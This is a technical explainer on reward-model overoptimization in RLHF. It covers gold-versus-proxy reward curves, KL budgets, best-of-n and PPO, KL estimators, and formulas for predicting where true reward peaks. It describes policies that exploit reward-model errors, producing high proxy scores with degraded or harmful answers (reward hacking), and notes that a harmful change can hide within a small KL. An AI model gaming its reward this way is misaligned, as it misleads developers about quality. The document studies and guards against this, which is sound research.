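# Predicting where true reward peaks: using reward-model overoptimization curves to set KL budgets and stopping points

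## What is a gold-versus-proxy reward curve, and what would predicting its peak allow?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now use RLHF after pretraining, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The third step is the weak point because the reward model's score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a language model optimized far enough against it ends up with high scores and bad answers.

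A gold-versus-proxy reward curve plots two rewards against how far optimization has gone. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward is whatever the experimenters treat as the truth. The proxy reward keeps climbing, while the gold reward usually climbs to a peak and then falls. Nobody sees the gold reward in an ordinary training run, so it would be very useful to predict where it will peak.

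### The moving parts

Preference data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. People usually do the marking, since comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

A reward model is a neural network, normally a language model with an extra output, that returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Training usually fits those numbers to the preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning the comparison:

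$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\right)}$$

Only the difference between scores matters here, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The raw scores of two reward models therefore have no common zero.

The policy is the language model being optimized, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the model it starts from, usually a supervised fine-tuned model.

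One way to push a policy towards higher reward is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy's weights in many small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the reference policy.

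Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the preference pairs with a simple classification loss and needs no separate reward model. The policy itself defines an implicit reward, equal to λ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

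$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To calculate the KL, we sample prompts, let the policy π answer them, and divide each answer's probability under π by its probability under the reference policy. The KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At 3 nats, the policy's answers are typically about 20 times (e³) more likely under π than under the reference policy. The KL does not measure whether the policy's answers have improved.

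### The rise and fall under human judges

The peak appeared in human evaluations before anyone had a formula for it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized a range of PPO policies against an early version of their reward model, varying λ so that some policies stayed near the reference policy and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

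Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

Samples from a policy at a KL of 250, the far end of the curve, show the failure. The summaries of a post about wanting to take up gymnastics and a post about a landlord who won't fix a fridge follow the same strange template, with someone who "stubbornly postponees" something, a row of question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The final policies they used in the rest of the paper had KLs of 14 and 18 nats.

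In this stage, called overoptimization, proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The summarization result is good evidence for the shape of the curve because the judges were people. It is much weaker evidence about where the peak lies in general, because it comes from one reward model on one task and doesn't show how the peak would move with a larger reward model or more data.

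### Why the experiments need a stand-in for people

Drawing many such curves with human judges is expensive. Measuring a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, so twenty points on each of eight curves would take about 400,000. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons in their main dataset, and their training set alone took thousands of labeller hours. Even a standard error of one percentage point may be too large near the peak, where the curve is flat and neighbouring policies differ very little.

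Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model and treating its score as the true reward. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on instruction-following. Smaller reward models then learn to imitate it from comparisons, as ordinary reward models learn to imitate people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small model imitating a powerful gold model simulates a large proxy imitating the very large "human" reward model in people's heads.

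The experiment runs as follows.

1. The policy writes pairs of responses to a broad range of natural-language instructions. The gold model scores both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher score always counts as preferred. (Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.)
2. This gives 100,000 comparisons. The experimenters hold out 10% to measure the reward models' validation loss and train on the other 90,000.
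3. They train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two even smaller ones did barely better than chance, and they dropped them.
4. They optimize a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and separately with PPO. The policy has 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments and 6 billion in a comparison of policy sizes. The PPO runs have no KL penalty, except in one set of runs that tests the penalty.
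5. Along the way they score the responses with the proxy and with the gold model, and plot both scores against the distance from the initial policy, which is the reference policy here.

Because reward scores have no common zero, Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages 0. Every curve therefore starts at the origin, and its height is the gain over the initial policy. They also scale the gold scores to a variance of one. The proxies were trained on labels that treated every preference as certain, so their scores overstate or understate the gold model's confidence. To correct this, they rescale the proxy scores using labels that include that confidence.

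The gold score on a single prompt jumps around as n grows, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts. One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy with 12 million parameters. At n = 10 the winning response is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winning response is about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it describes a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

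The riddle also shows a limit of the design, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, yet its scores are treated as the truth by stipulation. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They also worry that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. In their experiments the gold model and the proxies share an architecture. If they also share flaws, a policy could exploit the same flaw in both, and the gold score would not reveal it. A peak measured this way may then come later than the peak human judges would find, but the direction of the error is a guess that this design cannot test.

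The design has nevertheless become standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Computing a gold score takes one pass through a network, so an experimenter can collect hundreds of points per curve, enough to fit a formula with a rising term and a falling one.

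### A budget and a stopping point

Suppose the fits are good and a developer knows roughly where the gold reward will peak. There are two ways to act on that.

A KL budget is a limit, in nats, that the developer sets before the run. Aouad and colleagues write the whole problem in these terms, with r̂ for the proxy reward and K for the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le K$$

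A stopping point is the training step, checkpoint or value of n at which optimization ends. For best-of-n, a stopping point and a KL budget are nearly interchangeable, because n determines the KL. Stiennon and colleagues compute the KL as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 5.2 at n = 512. A budget of 5 nats therefore means stopping at an n of about 400.

With PPO, a KL budget doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps, because the KL a run has used after 500 steps depends on the learning rate, the reward model and much else. "Stop at step 500" therefore applies only to one particular run. The budget transfers better between runs, but enforcing it requires measuring the KL during training. Setting the penalty strength λ can't replace that measurement, because runs with the same λ can end at different KLs. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.05 for three of their PPO policies,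 which ended up at 14, 18 and 19 nats.

A developer can also choose a stopping point without a KL budget, by having people judge a series of checkpoints and keeping the best one, but this requires new labels on every run. Predicting the peak would avoid most of that labeling. The training log doesn't reveal the peak, because the proxy reward and the KL both keep rising past it. With a trustworthy prediction, the developer could set the budget first and have people judge only a few checkpoints around it. The prediction would also show, before anyone trained a larger reward model, how much further optimization could safely go with that model.

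### Three predictions of unequal difficulty

People who say that overoptimization is predictable can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the early part of a run predicts the later part. The developer measures gold reward at low KL, fits a curve and extends it. Gao and colleagues set up a test of this kind for best-of-n by choosing their formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before collecting data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is the easiest prediction because the policy, reward model, prompts and algorithm stay the same and only the amount of optimization changes, so the only requirement is that the shape of the curve holds. However, the prediction needs gold measurements from the same run, and the early part of a curve is mostly rise, so it shows little about how steeply reward will fall.

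A stronger claim is that a trend across reward models predicts the curve for a new one. The developer fits curves for several reward models, plots the fitted coefficients against a property such as parameter count, and reads off the values for a reward model that nobody has yet optimized against. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients varied smoothly enough with reward-model size to predict peak gold scores this way. The benefit is large because the new run needs no gold measurements. But both the curve's shape and the trend have to hold, and an error in either moves the predicted peak. The trend was also measured with one policy size, 90,000 training comparisons and one gold model, and it may not hold if these change.

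Predicting the peak is hardest when the fit comes from a different algorithm or domain. A trend across reward-model sizes can be extended to a new size because size is a number, but no numerical scale connects best-of-n to PPO, or summarizing Reddit posts to writing code. Gao and colleagues needed a different formula for each of their two algorithms, and both the improvement and the decline in true reward took far more KL with PPO than with best-of-n. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across algorithms. The trend across reward-model sizes can't be applied to DPO, because DPO has no separate reward model.

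A new domain changes the prompts, the preference data and the meaning of gold reward. Gao and colleagues address this only in a footnote, where they say they saw visually similar results in a second environment, WebGPT, in which a model answers questions with the help of web pages. Similar-looking curves can still peak in different places, and a developer who reused an old KL budget in a new domain could not tell from the training log that the peak had moved.

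## Should optimization be measured in KL, its square root, training steps or samples?

The square root of KL, written d, has the best support as the axis for fitting a gold-reward curve. KL itself is more convenient for limiting a run, and a peak found on either axis converts exactly to the other. The number of samples n is a good control for best-of-n, where it fixes the KL at least approximately. Training steps are the easiest to count, but a stopping point measured in steps is the hardest to transfer between runs. None of these quantities measures how much the optimizer has exploited the reward model's errors, which is what a developer would like to know.

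### From samples to KL in best-of-n

With best-of-n, the KL follows from n by a short argument. Sort all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward and give each one a rank u between 0 and 1, so that a response at u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the reference policy writes. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The reference density is 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the two densities, and the KL is the average of its logarithm:

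$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats at n = 10, 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.00 nats at n = 60,000. The corresponding values of d are 1.18, 2.43 and 3.16.

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so any reward model gives the same KL at a given n, even one whose scores are unrelated to quality.

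The choice of axis also changes how large an extrapolation looks. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula beyond n = 1,000, using up to 60 times as many samples. That is 1.7 times the KL and only 1.3 times its square root, d. The relevant figure is 1.3 because their formula is a function of d.

For years researchers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL of best-of-n sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that no two samples are identical, but a language model can write the same response twice. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. For large n the policy almost always returns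 the better output, and its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

What matters is n multiplied by ε, the probability of the winning response under the reference policy. If nε is far below 1, repeats are rare and the formula is close. If nε is far above 1, the gap is large and grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues tried a few hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B IT, an open Google model. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already clearly too high at n of about 20. They propose estimating the KL from ε instead. Write KLₙ for the old formula and q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that n draws all miss a response of probability ε:

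$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = q\left[\mathrm{KL}_n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right] + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}$$

When nε is tiny, the left-hand term dominates and the estimate reduces to the old formula. When nε is large, the estimate approaches log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives that one response. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, on average, it is also never below the true KL. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

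Most responses in Gao and colleagues' experiments are presumably long enough for repeats to be rare, though a two-word answer like "A sponge" could easily turn up many times in 60,000 draws. A developer who only uses best-of-n can ignore the error because they set n directly. The error matters if someone uses the peak KL from a best-of-n curve as a budget elsewhere. The true KL at that peak is lower than the formula's value, so the budget would be too large.

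### Estimating KL in a PPO run

PPO has no such formula, so the KL has to be estimated from samples. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* computes each response's log ratio by summing its tokens' log-probabilities under each of the two models and subtracting one sum from the other.

The average of these log ratios can be very noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can even come out negative, although a KL never is. The noise depends heavily on the estimator. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three of them. Write ρ for the probability of a sampled response under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy:

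$$k_1 = -\log \rho \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2 \qquad k_3 = (\rho - 1) - \log \rho$$

The plain estimator, k₁, is unbiased, but its samples are often negative when the policies are close. Squaring, as in k₂, ensures that samples are never negative but introduces some bias. The extra term in k₃, ρ − 1, averages to zero, so k₃ is unbiased. It is also never negative, because log ρ never exceeds its tangent line, ρ − 1.

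Schulman tried all three on two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. The table gives his results at true KLs of 0.005 and 0.5. The last row extends his example to 5 nats, using the exact formulas for normal distributions. Spread is the standard deviation of a single sample divided by the true KL.

| True KL (nats) | Spread of k₁ | Bias of k₂ | Spread of k₂ | Spread of k₃ |
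|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 250% | 3.5 | 30 |

At 0.005 nats, a standard error of 10% takes about 40,000 samples with k₁ and about 200 with k₃. At 5 nats, it takes about 40 with k₁ and almost 90,000 with k₃. These figures assume normally distributed log ratios, which language models don't produce, so they are only a guide. But k₃ has the same problem at high KL without that assumption, because ρ is the exponential of the log ratio and a few samples with a very large ρ dominate the average. At the KLs where gold reward tends to peak, k₁ on whole responses is the safer choice.

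Training code often applies k₃ to single tokens rather than to whole responses, and k₃ works well there because the KL is small. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the whole-response KL is the sum of the KLs at each token. A 200-token answer with an average of 0.05 nats per token has a whole-response KL of 10 nats, and a training log might show either number as "KL".

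PPO usually applies the KL penalty token by token too. *Safe RLHF* (2023) subtracts λ times each token's log ratio from that token's reward, and adds the reward model's score only at the last token. The penalties sum to λ times the log ratio of the whole response.

PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one such function, adds that the estimate is unbiased only if the scored tokens were sampled from the policy being measured. With tokens from another source, the result is never negative, but it doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. PPO usually makes several updates on each batch, so a KL computed on the old batch after those updates is slightly off.

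Whole-response KL depends on length, so if a policy learns to write answers twice as long with the same drift per token, its KL doubles. This is a realistic worry because Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. A budget in whole-response nats counts this increase, which a per-token average would miss. But because the total depends on length, a budget that suits short summaries may be far too tight for long essays.

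Some training code also clips each response's log ratio to a range from −τ to τ so that a few extreme responses cannot dominate a batch. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out what this costs. A smaller τ reduces sampling noise, but it also shortens every log ratio beyond τ, and that error remains however many responses one samples. It changes the penalized objective by at most λ times the average overshoot, E[max(|ℓ| − τ, 0)], where ℓ is the unclipped log ratio. To balance the two errors, they choose τ so that it clips this fraction of responses:

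$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2mK}}\right)$$

Here m is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses to each prompt, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 14% of the log ratios for 1,000 prompts and about 4% for 10,000.

Tang and colleagues designed the rule to tighten an error bound on the training objective. When plotting a curve, any clipping distorts the high-KL end, where log ratios are largest. With τ = 10, the measured KL of a policy whose true KL is 20 nats can't exceed 10, so a long decline in gold reward would look like a sudden drop. Logging the unclipped ratio avoids this and requires no extra computation, even if the training loss uses the clipped one.

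### Why a step count does not transfer

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that reached 4 nats after 100 steps would reach about 16 after 200 steps and about 100 after 500, while d would rise from 2 to about 4 and then 10.

Near the starting point, KL is quadratic in the change to the model's parameters. If each update moves the parameters about the same distance in about the same direction, d (the square root of KL) grows in proportion to the number of updates. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, and KL itself would grow in proportion to their number. The quadratic growth of KL therefore suggests that successive PPO updates keep pushing the same way, although Gao and colleagues report the growth without testing this explanation. They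 also use the pattern when they assume that distances in d add up over several rounds of RLHF with fresh reward models.

Within one run, steps and d are nearly proportional, but the constant of proportionality differs between runs. Doubling the learning rate moves the policy roughly twice as far per step, so the KL at a given step is about four times as large. A larger batch averages more responses into each gradient, which makes updates less noisy but uses more samples per step. PPO's clipping also slows the growth of KL by removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. Gao and colleagues also found that their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion one after the same number of steps. With a strong enough KL penalty, the KL levels off while the number of steps keeps increasing.

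The same thing happens with methods that have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, and tracked quality over one epoch. Among their 6.9-billion-parameter models, most runs with a weak penalty did best within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as their KL rose. Training for a full epoch would have been a bad rule for these runs, and stopping after a quarter of an epoch is a rule specific to that penalty and dataset.

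A KL value has a better chance of transferring between runs than a step count because it depends on the policy, not on how training reached it. Two runs with different learning rates can pass through similar policies at different steps. But similar KL doesn't guarantee similar policies, and KL doesn't always rise steadily. Gao and colleagues saw it increase almost monotonically, whereas *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows a standard PPO run in which KL overshot and then fell as training converged, forming a hook in the plot of reward against KL. An automatic stop at a target KL could trigger during the overshoot, before the run reaches its better policies.

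### The case for the square root

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced the square root of KL to this literature in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with PPO and plotted the reward model's score against √KL. The curves were approximately straight, and they were also roughly parallel across policy sizes when every policy trained against the same reward model.

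Bai and colleagues explain the linear relation between reward and √KL with a series expansion. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount δπ. KL is zero at the initial policy and cannot be negative, so it has no linear term in δπ and grows as the square of δπ. Reward does have a linear term, because the initial policy was not optimized for reward and there is no reason for it to be at a maximum. The change in reward is therefore proportional to δπ, and so to √KL. They infer that most of RLHF training stays in the region where the expansion holds. They also speculate that a small model's line of reward against √KL, shifted to a larger model's starting score, could predict the larger model's reward.

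The straight lines describe proxy reward. Bai and colleagues tested the proxy by splitting their comparisons in half, training one reward model on each half and optimizing against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model gave lower scores. The line is approximate even for proxy reward, since Gao and colleagues found a bend at low KL and a linear fit to their best-of-n proxy scores did not work well.

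Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on direct alignment, which used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward, give better evidence for plotting gold reward against d, the square root of KL. A quadratic in KL fitted their win rates with about twice the error of the formula in d that Gao and colleagues had used for PPO. A quadratic in d did about as well as that formula, so most of the improvement came from changing the axis rather than the type of curve.

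Taking the square root of KL doesn't reorder the policies, so a peak at d = 3 is a peak at 9 nats. But squaring d to get back to KL roughly doubles small percentage errors, so an estimate of d that is 10% too high gives a KL budget that is 21% too high.

### KL in the other direction, and chi-squared

KL depends on its direction. KL from policy to reference becomes large when the policy writes things the reference policy almost never would, while KL from reference to policy becomes large when the policy stops writing things the reference policy often did. A developer can estimate KL from reference to policy by sampling responses from the reference policy and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

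Another candidate is the chi-squared divergence, χ². It averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, so large probability ratios count far more heavily than in KL. Close to the reference policy the choice hardly matters. Schulman notes that KL belongs to a large family of divergences whose smooth members all reduce to the same quadratic distance, up to a constant, when the two distributions are nearly equal. Far from the reference policy they disagree wildly. The ranking argument from the start of the section gives all three for best-of-n, again assuming no repeated responses:

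| n | KL, policy to reference: log n − (n − 1)/n | KL, reference to policy: n − 1 − log n | χ²: (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.26 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 | 29,999 |

Win rate can still rise and then fall when KL is measured in the other direction. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted win rate against the square root of the KL from reference to policy. They estimated that KL using held-out preferred responses in place of samples from the reference policy, which is reasonable only because developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on such responses first. A budget set in one direction still can't be used in the other, because seven nats corresponds to best-of-10 when measured from reference to policy but to roughly best-of-3,000 when measured from policy to reference.

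The argument for χ² is that it can limit how much true reward is lost. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward that has a correlation r with true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. As the policy moves, the average error can move too, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can move by at most √χ². This gives a floor under the gain in true reward:

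$$r \cdot (\text{true gain}) \;\ge\; (\text{proxy gain}) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

A given amount of movement can do less harm when the proxy is better. The follow-up paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

With r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-10 gains 1.54 standard deviations of proxy reward, the deduction is 1.24, and the guaranteed true gain is about 0.37. At n = 1,000 the proxy gain is 3.24 and the deduction is 13.4, so the bound no longer guarantees any true gain. Tang and colleagues have a related bound, which multiplies the reward model's typical error on its training distribution by √(1 + χ²). At n = 1,000 the multiplier is 22, so a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could in principle grow to more than the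 whole scale. Both bounds describe worst cases, so the loss of a guarantee doesn't show that gold reward has peaked.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of only the actions chosen in a given situation. The distinction matters when a small change in behaviour leads to new situations, as it can for an agent or in a long conversation. For a single response to a fixed prompt, with the whole response treated as one action, the two comparisons are the same because the policy doesn't influence the prompts.

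In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF, penalizing occupancy distance improved true reward in all four settings. The χ² penalty was less sensitive to its strength than the KL penalty and often did better. This is good evidence for χ² as a penalty, but a quantity used as the axis of a fitted curve must also be easy to estimate. χ² depends on rare responses with enormous probability ratios, so a modest sample can miss most of its value.

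### Changes that KL counts wrongly

Gao and colleagues, whose curves did most to make KL the standard axis, found that it gives clean trends and consistent peaks for one fixed optimization method. They warn against using it to compare algorithms. They also point out that some policy changes unrelated to the reward raise the KL without raising either proxy or gold reward, and that an extremely small but well-targeted change can substantially alter the policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

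The size of the KL doesn't reliably show how much a policy's answers have improved or worsened. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and training makes the policy do so every time, with everything after it unchanged. The KL is then log 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-270, but the answers are no better or worse. Now suppose instead that the policy changes on only one prompt in 1,000, where it always gives a harmful response that the reference policy would give with probability e⁻²⁰. The KL on that prompt is 20 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.02 nats, too small to notice on a training curve.

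Switching to χ² would help only with the harmful response, which contributes about 485,000 to χ² and would be hard to miss if it appeared in the sample. The harmless "Certainly!" contributes 99, as much as the entire χ² of best-of-200 sampling.

Using either distance also assumes that the reference policy is worth staying near. *DAPO* (2025) drops the KL term when training for long chains of reasoning with checkable answers, because the model can move far from its starting point and the restriction is unnecessary.

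## What formula fits the curve, and where does it put the peak?

Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with one formula for best-of-n and another for PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, and d is the square root of the KL. In both formulas the ratio α/β determines the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. The formulas fit the measured curves well, but the predicted peak depends heavily on β, and measurements from early in a run provide little information about β.

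### What the two coefficients mean

The formulas are easiest to read after dividing by d, which gives the average gain per unit of d so far. For best-of-n, this average starts at α and falls by β with each unit of d. For PPO, it falls by about 0.69β each time d doubles, so it drops by the same amount from d = 4 to d = 8 as from d = 2 to d = 4. This is why the PPO curve bends over much more slowly.

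In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope. In the PPO formula, it is the gain at 1 nat, where log d is zero. The two β's have different units (reward per nat for best-of-n, reward per square root of a nat for PPO), so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared.

Doubling every gold score doubles both α and β, so their ratio doesn't change. The scale of the gold reward therefore affects the peak's height but not its location.

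Both formulas are linear in α and β, so ordinary linear regression can fit them. The predictors are d and d² for best-of-n, and d and d log d for PPO.

### How Gao and colleagues arrived at them

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying different forms on their curves for reward models of various sizes trained on various amounts of data, not by deriving them from a theory. A good fit to those same curves is therefore weak evidence for the formulas. The best-of-n formula has better support, since they settled on it before collecting any data beyond 6 nats.

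The slope of the PPO formula, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, which implausibly makes the first tiny change to the policy infinitely valuable per unit of d. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the origin. This matters little for a single long run, because the slope grows by only 2.3β for each tenfold reduction in d, and the gain still goes to zero.

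The flaw does more harm if someone applies the formula to many short runs. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds of RLHF, each with a fresh reward model and each covering a distance d/k. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra term, βd log k, has no upper limit, so taken literally, the formula implies that infinitely many infinitely short rounds would be best. Gao and colleagues caution that the result can hold only up to some maximum k.

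Two replacements with a finite slope at the origin were tried. The first, d(α − β log(1 + d)), extrapolated substantially worse than the original formula. The second replaces the 1 with a fitted constant, which adds a third parameter.

The other replacement was a power law, d(α − βdᵞ), which also has a third parameter, γ. With γ = 1 it is the best-of-n formula. The best fits to the PPO curves had small values of γ, and in that range the power law turns into the PPO formula. To see this, write β = B/γ and α = A + B/γ:

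$$d\left(\alpha - \beta d^{\gamma}\right) = d\left(A - B\,\frac{d^{\gamma} - 1}{\gamma}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; d\,(A - B\log d) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 0$$

The two formulas are thus the γ = 1 case and the γ → 0 limit of one family. The PPO formula saves a parameter, and the infinite slope is the price. (A power law with tiny γ has a finite slope at the origin, α = A + B/γ, but it is enormous.)

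No formula fit the proxy score satisfactorily. Where a straight line in d failed, the gold-reward formulas did little better. They gave a much smaller β and predicted proxy scores that were too low at higher KL. For best-of-n, the predictions had to become too low eventually, because drawing more samples can't lower the expected highest proxy score, while d(α − βd) falls once d is large enough for any positive β. A developer therefore can't find the gold peak by predicting the proxy score and subtracting a predicted gap.

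### Deriving the peaks

At the peak the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For PPO:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = d^*\left(\alpha - \beta\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)\right) = \beta d^*$$

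Squaring d at the peak gives the KL there. The gain returns to zero where the bracket in each formula is zero, and beyond that point the policy is worse than the reference policy it started from.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Peak KL | (α/2β)² | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | (α/β)² | exp(2α/β) |
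| The same, as a multiple of the peak KL | 4 | e², about 7.4 |

The multiples in the last row don't depend on α or β. For the power law in between, the multiple is (1 + γ)^(2/γ), which is 4 at γ = 1 and rises toward 7.4 as γ approaches zero.

One plot in the original paper shows the peaks that the best-of-n formula predicts for different reward models, but its caption wrongly gives the "Max BoN gold scores" as α/2β. That expression is the value of d at the peak. The maximum score is α²/4β, which is α/2 times that value, so the two are equal only when α is 2. It is unclear from the caption whether the plot shows scores labeled with the wrong formula or locations labeled with the wrong name. The caption is the same in the version that Gao and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023.

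### Two invented examples

Suppose a best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25, with gold reward in standard deviations. These numbers are invented. The ratio α/β is 4, so the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. Setting log n − (n − 1)/n equal to 4 gives an n of about 147. The gain at the peak is 1² / (4 × 0.25) = 1 standard deviation. (Someone who took α/2β for the maximum score would expect 2.)

With these numbers, best-of-10 raises true reward by 0.83 of a standard deviation. Best-of-1,000 is past the peak but still raises it by 0.95, and best-of-60,000 by 0.66. The gain returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Nobody draws that many samples, so even a badly overoptimized best-of-n policy would usually still beat the reference policy.

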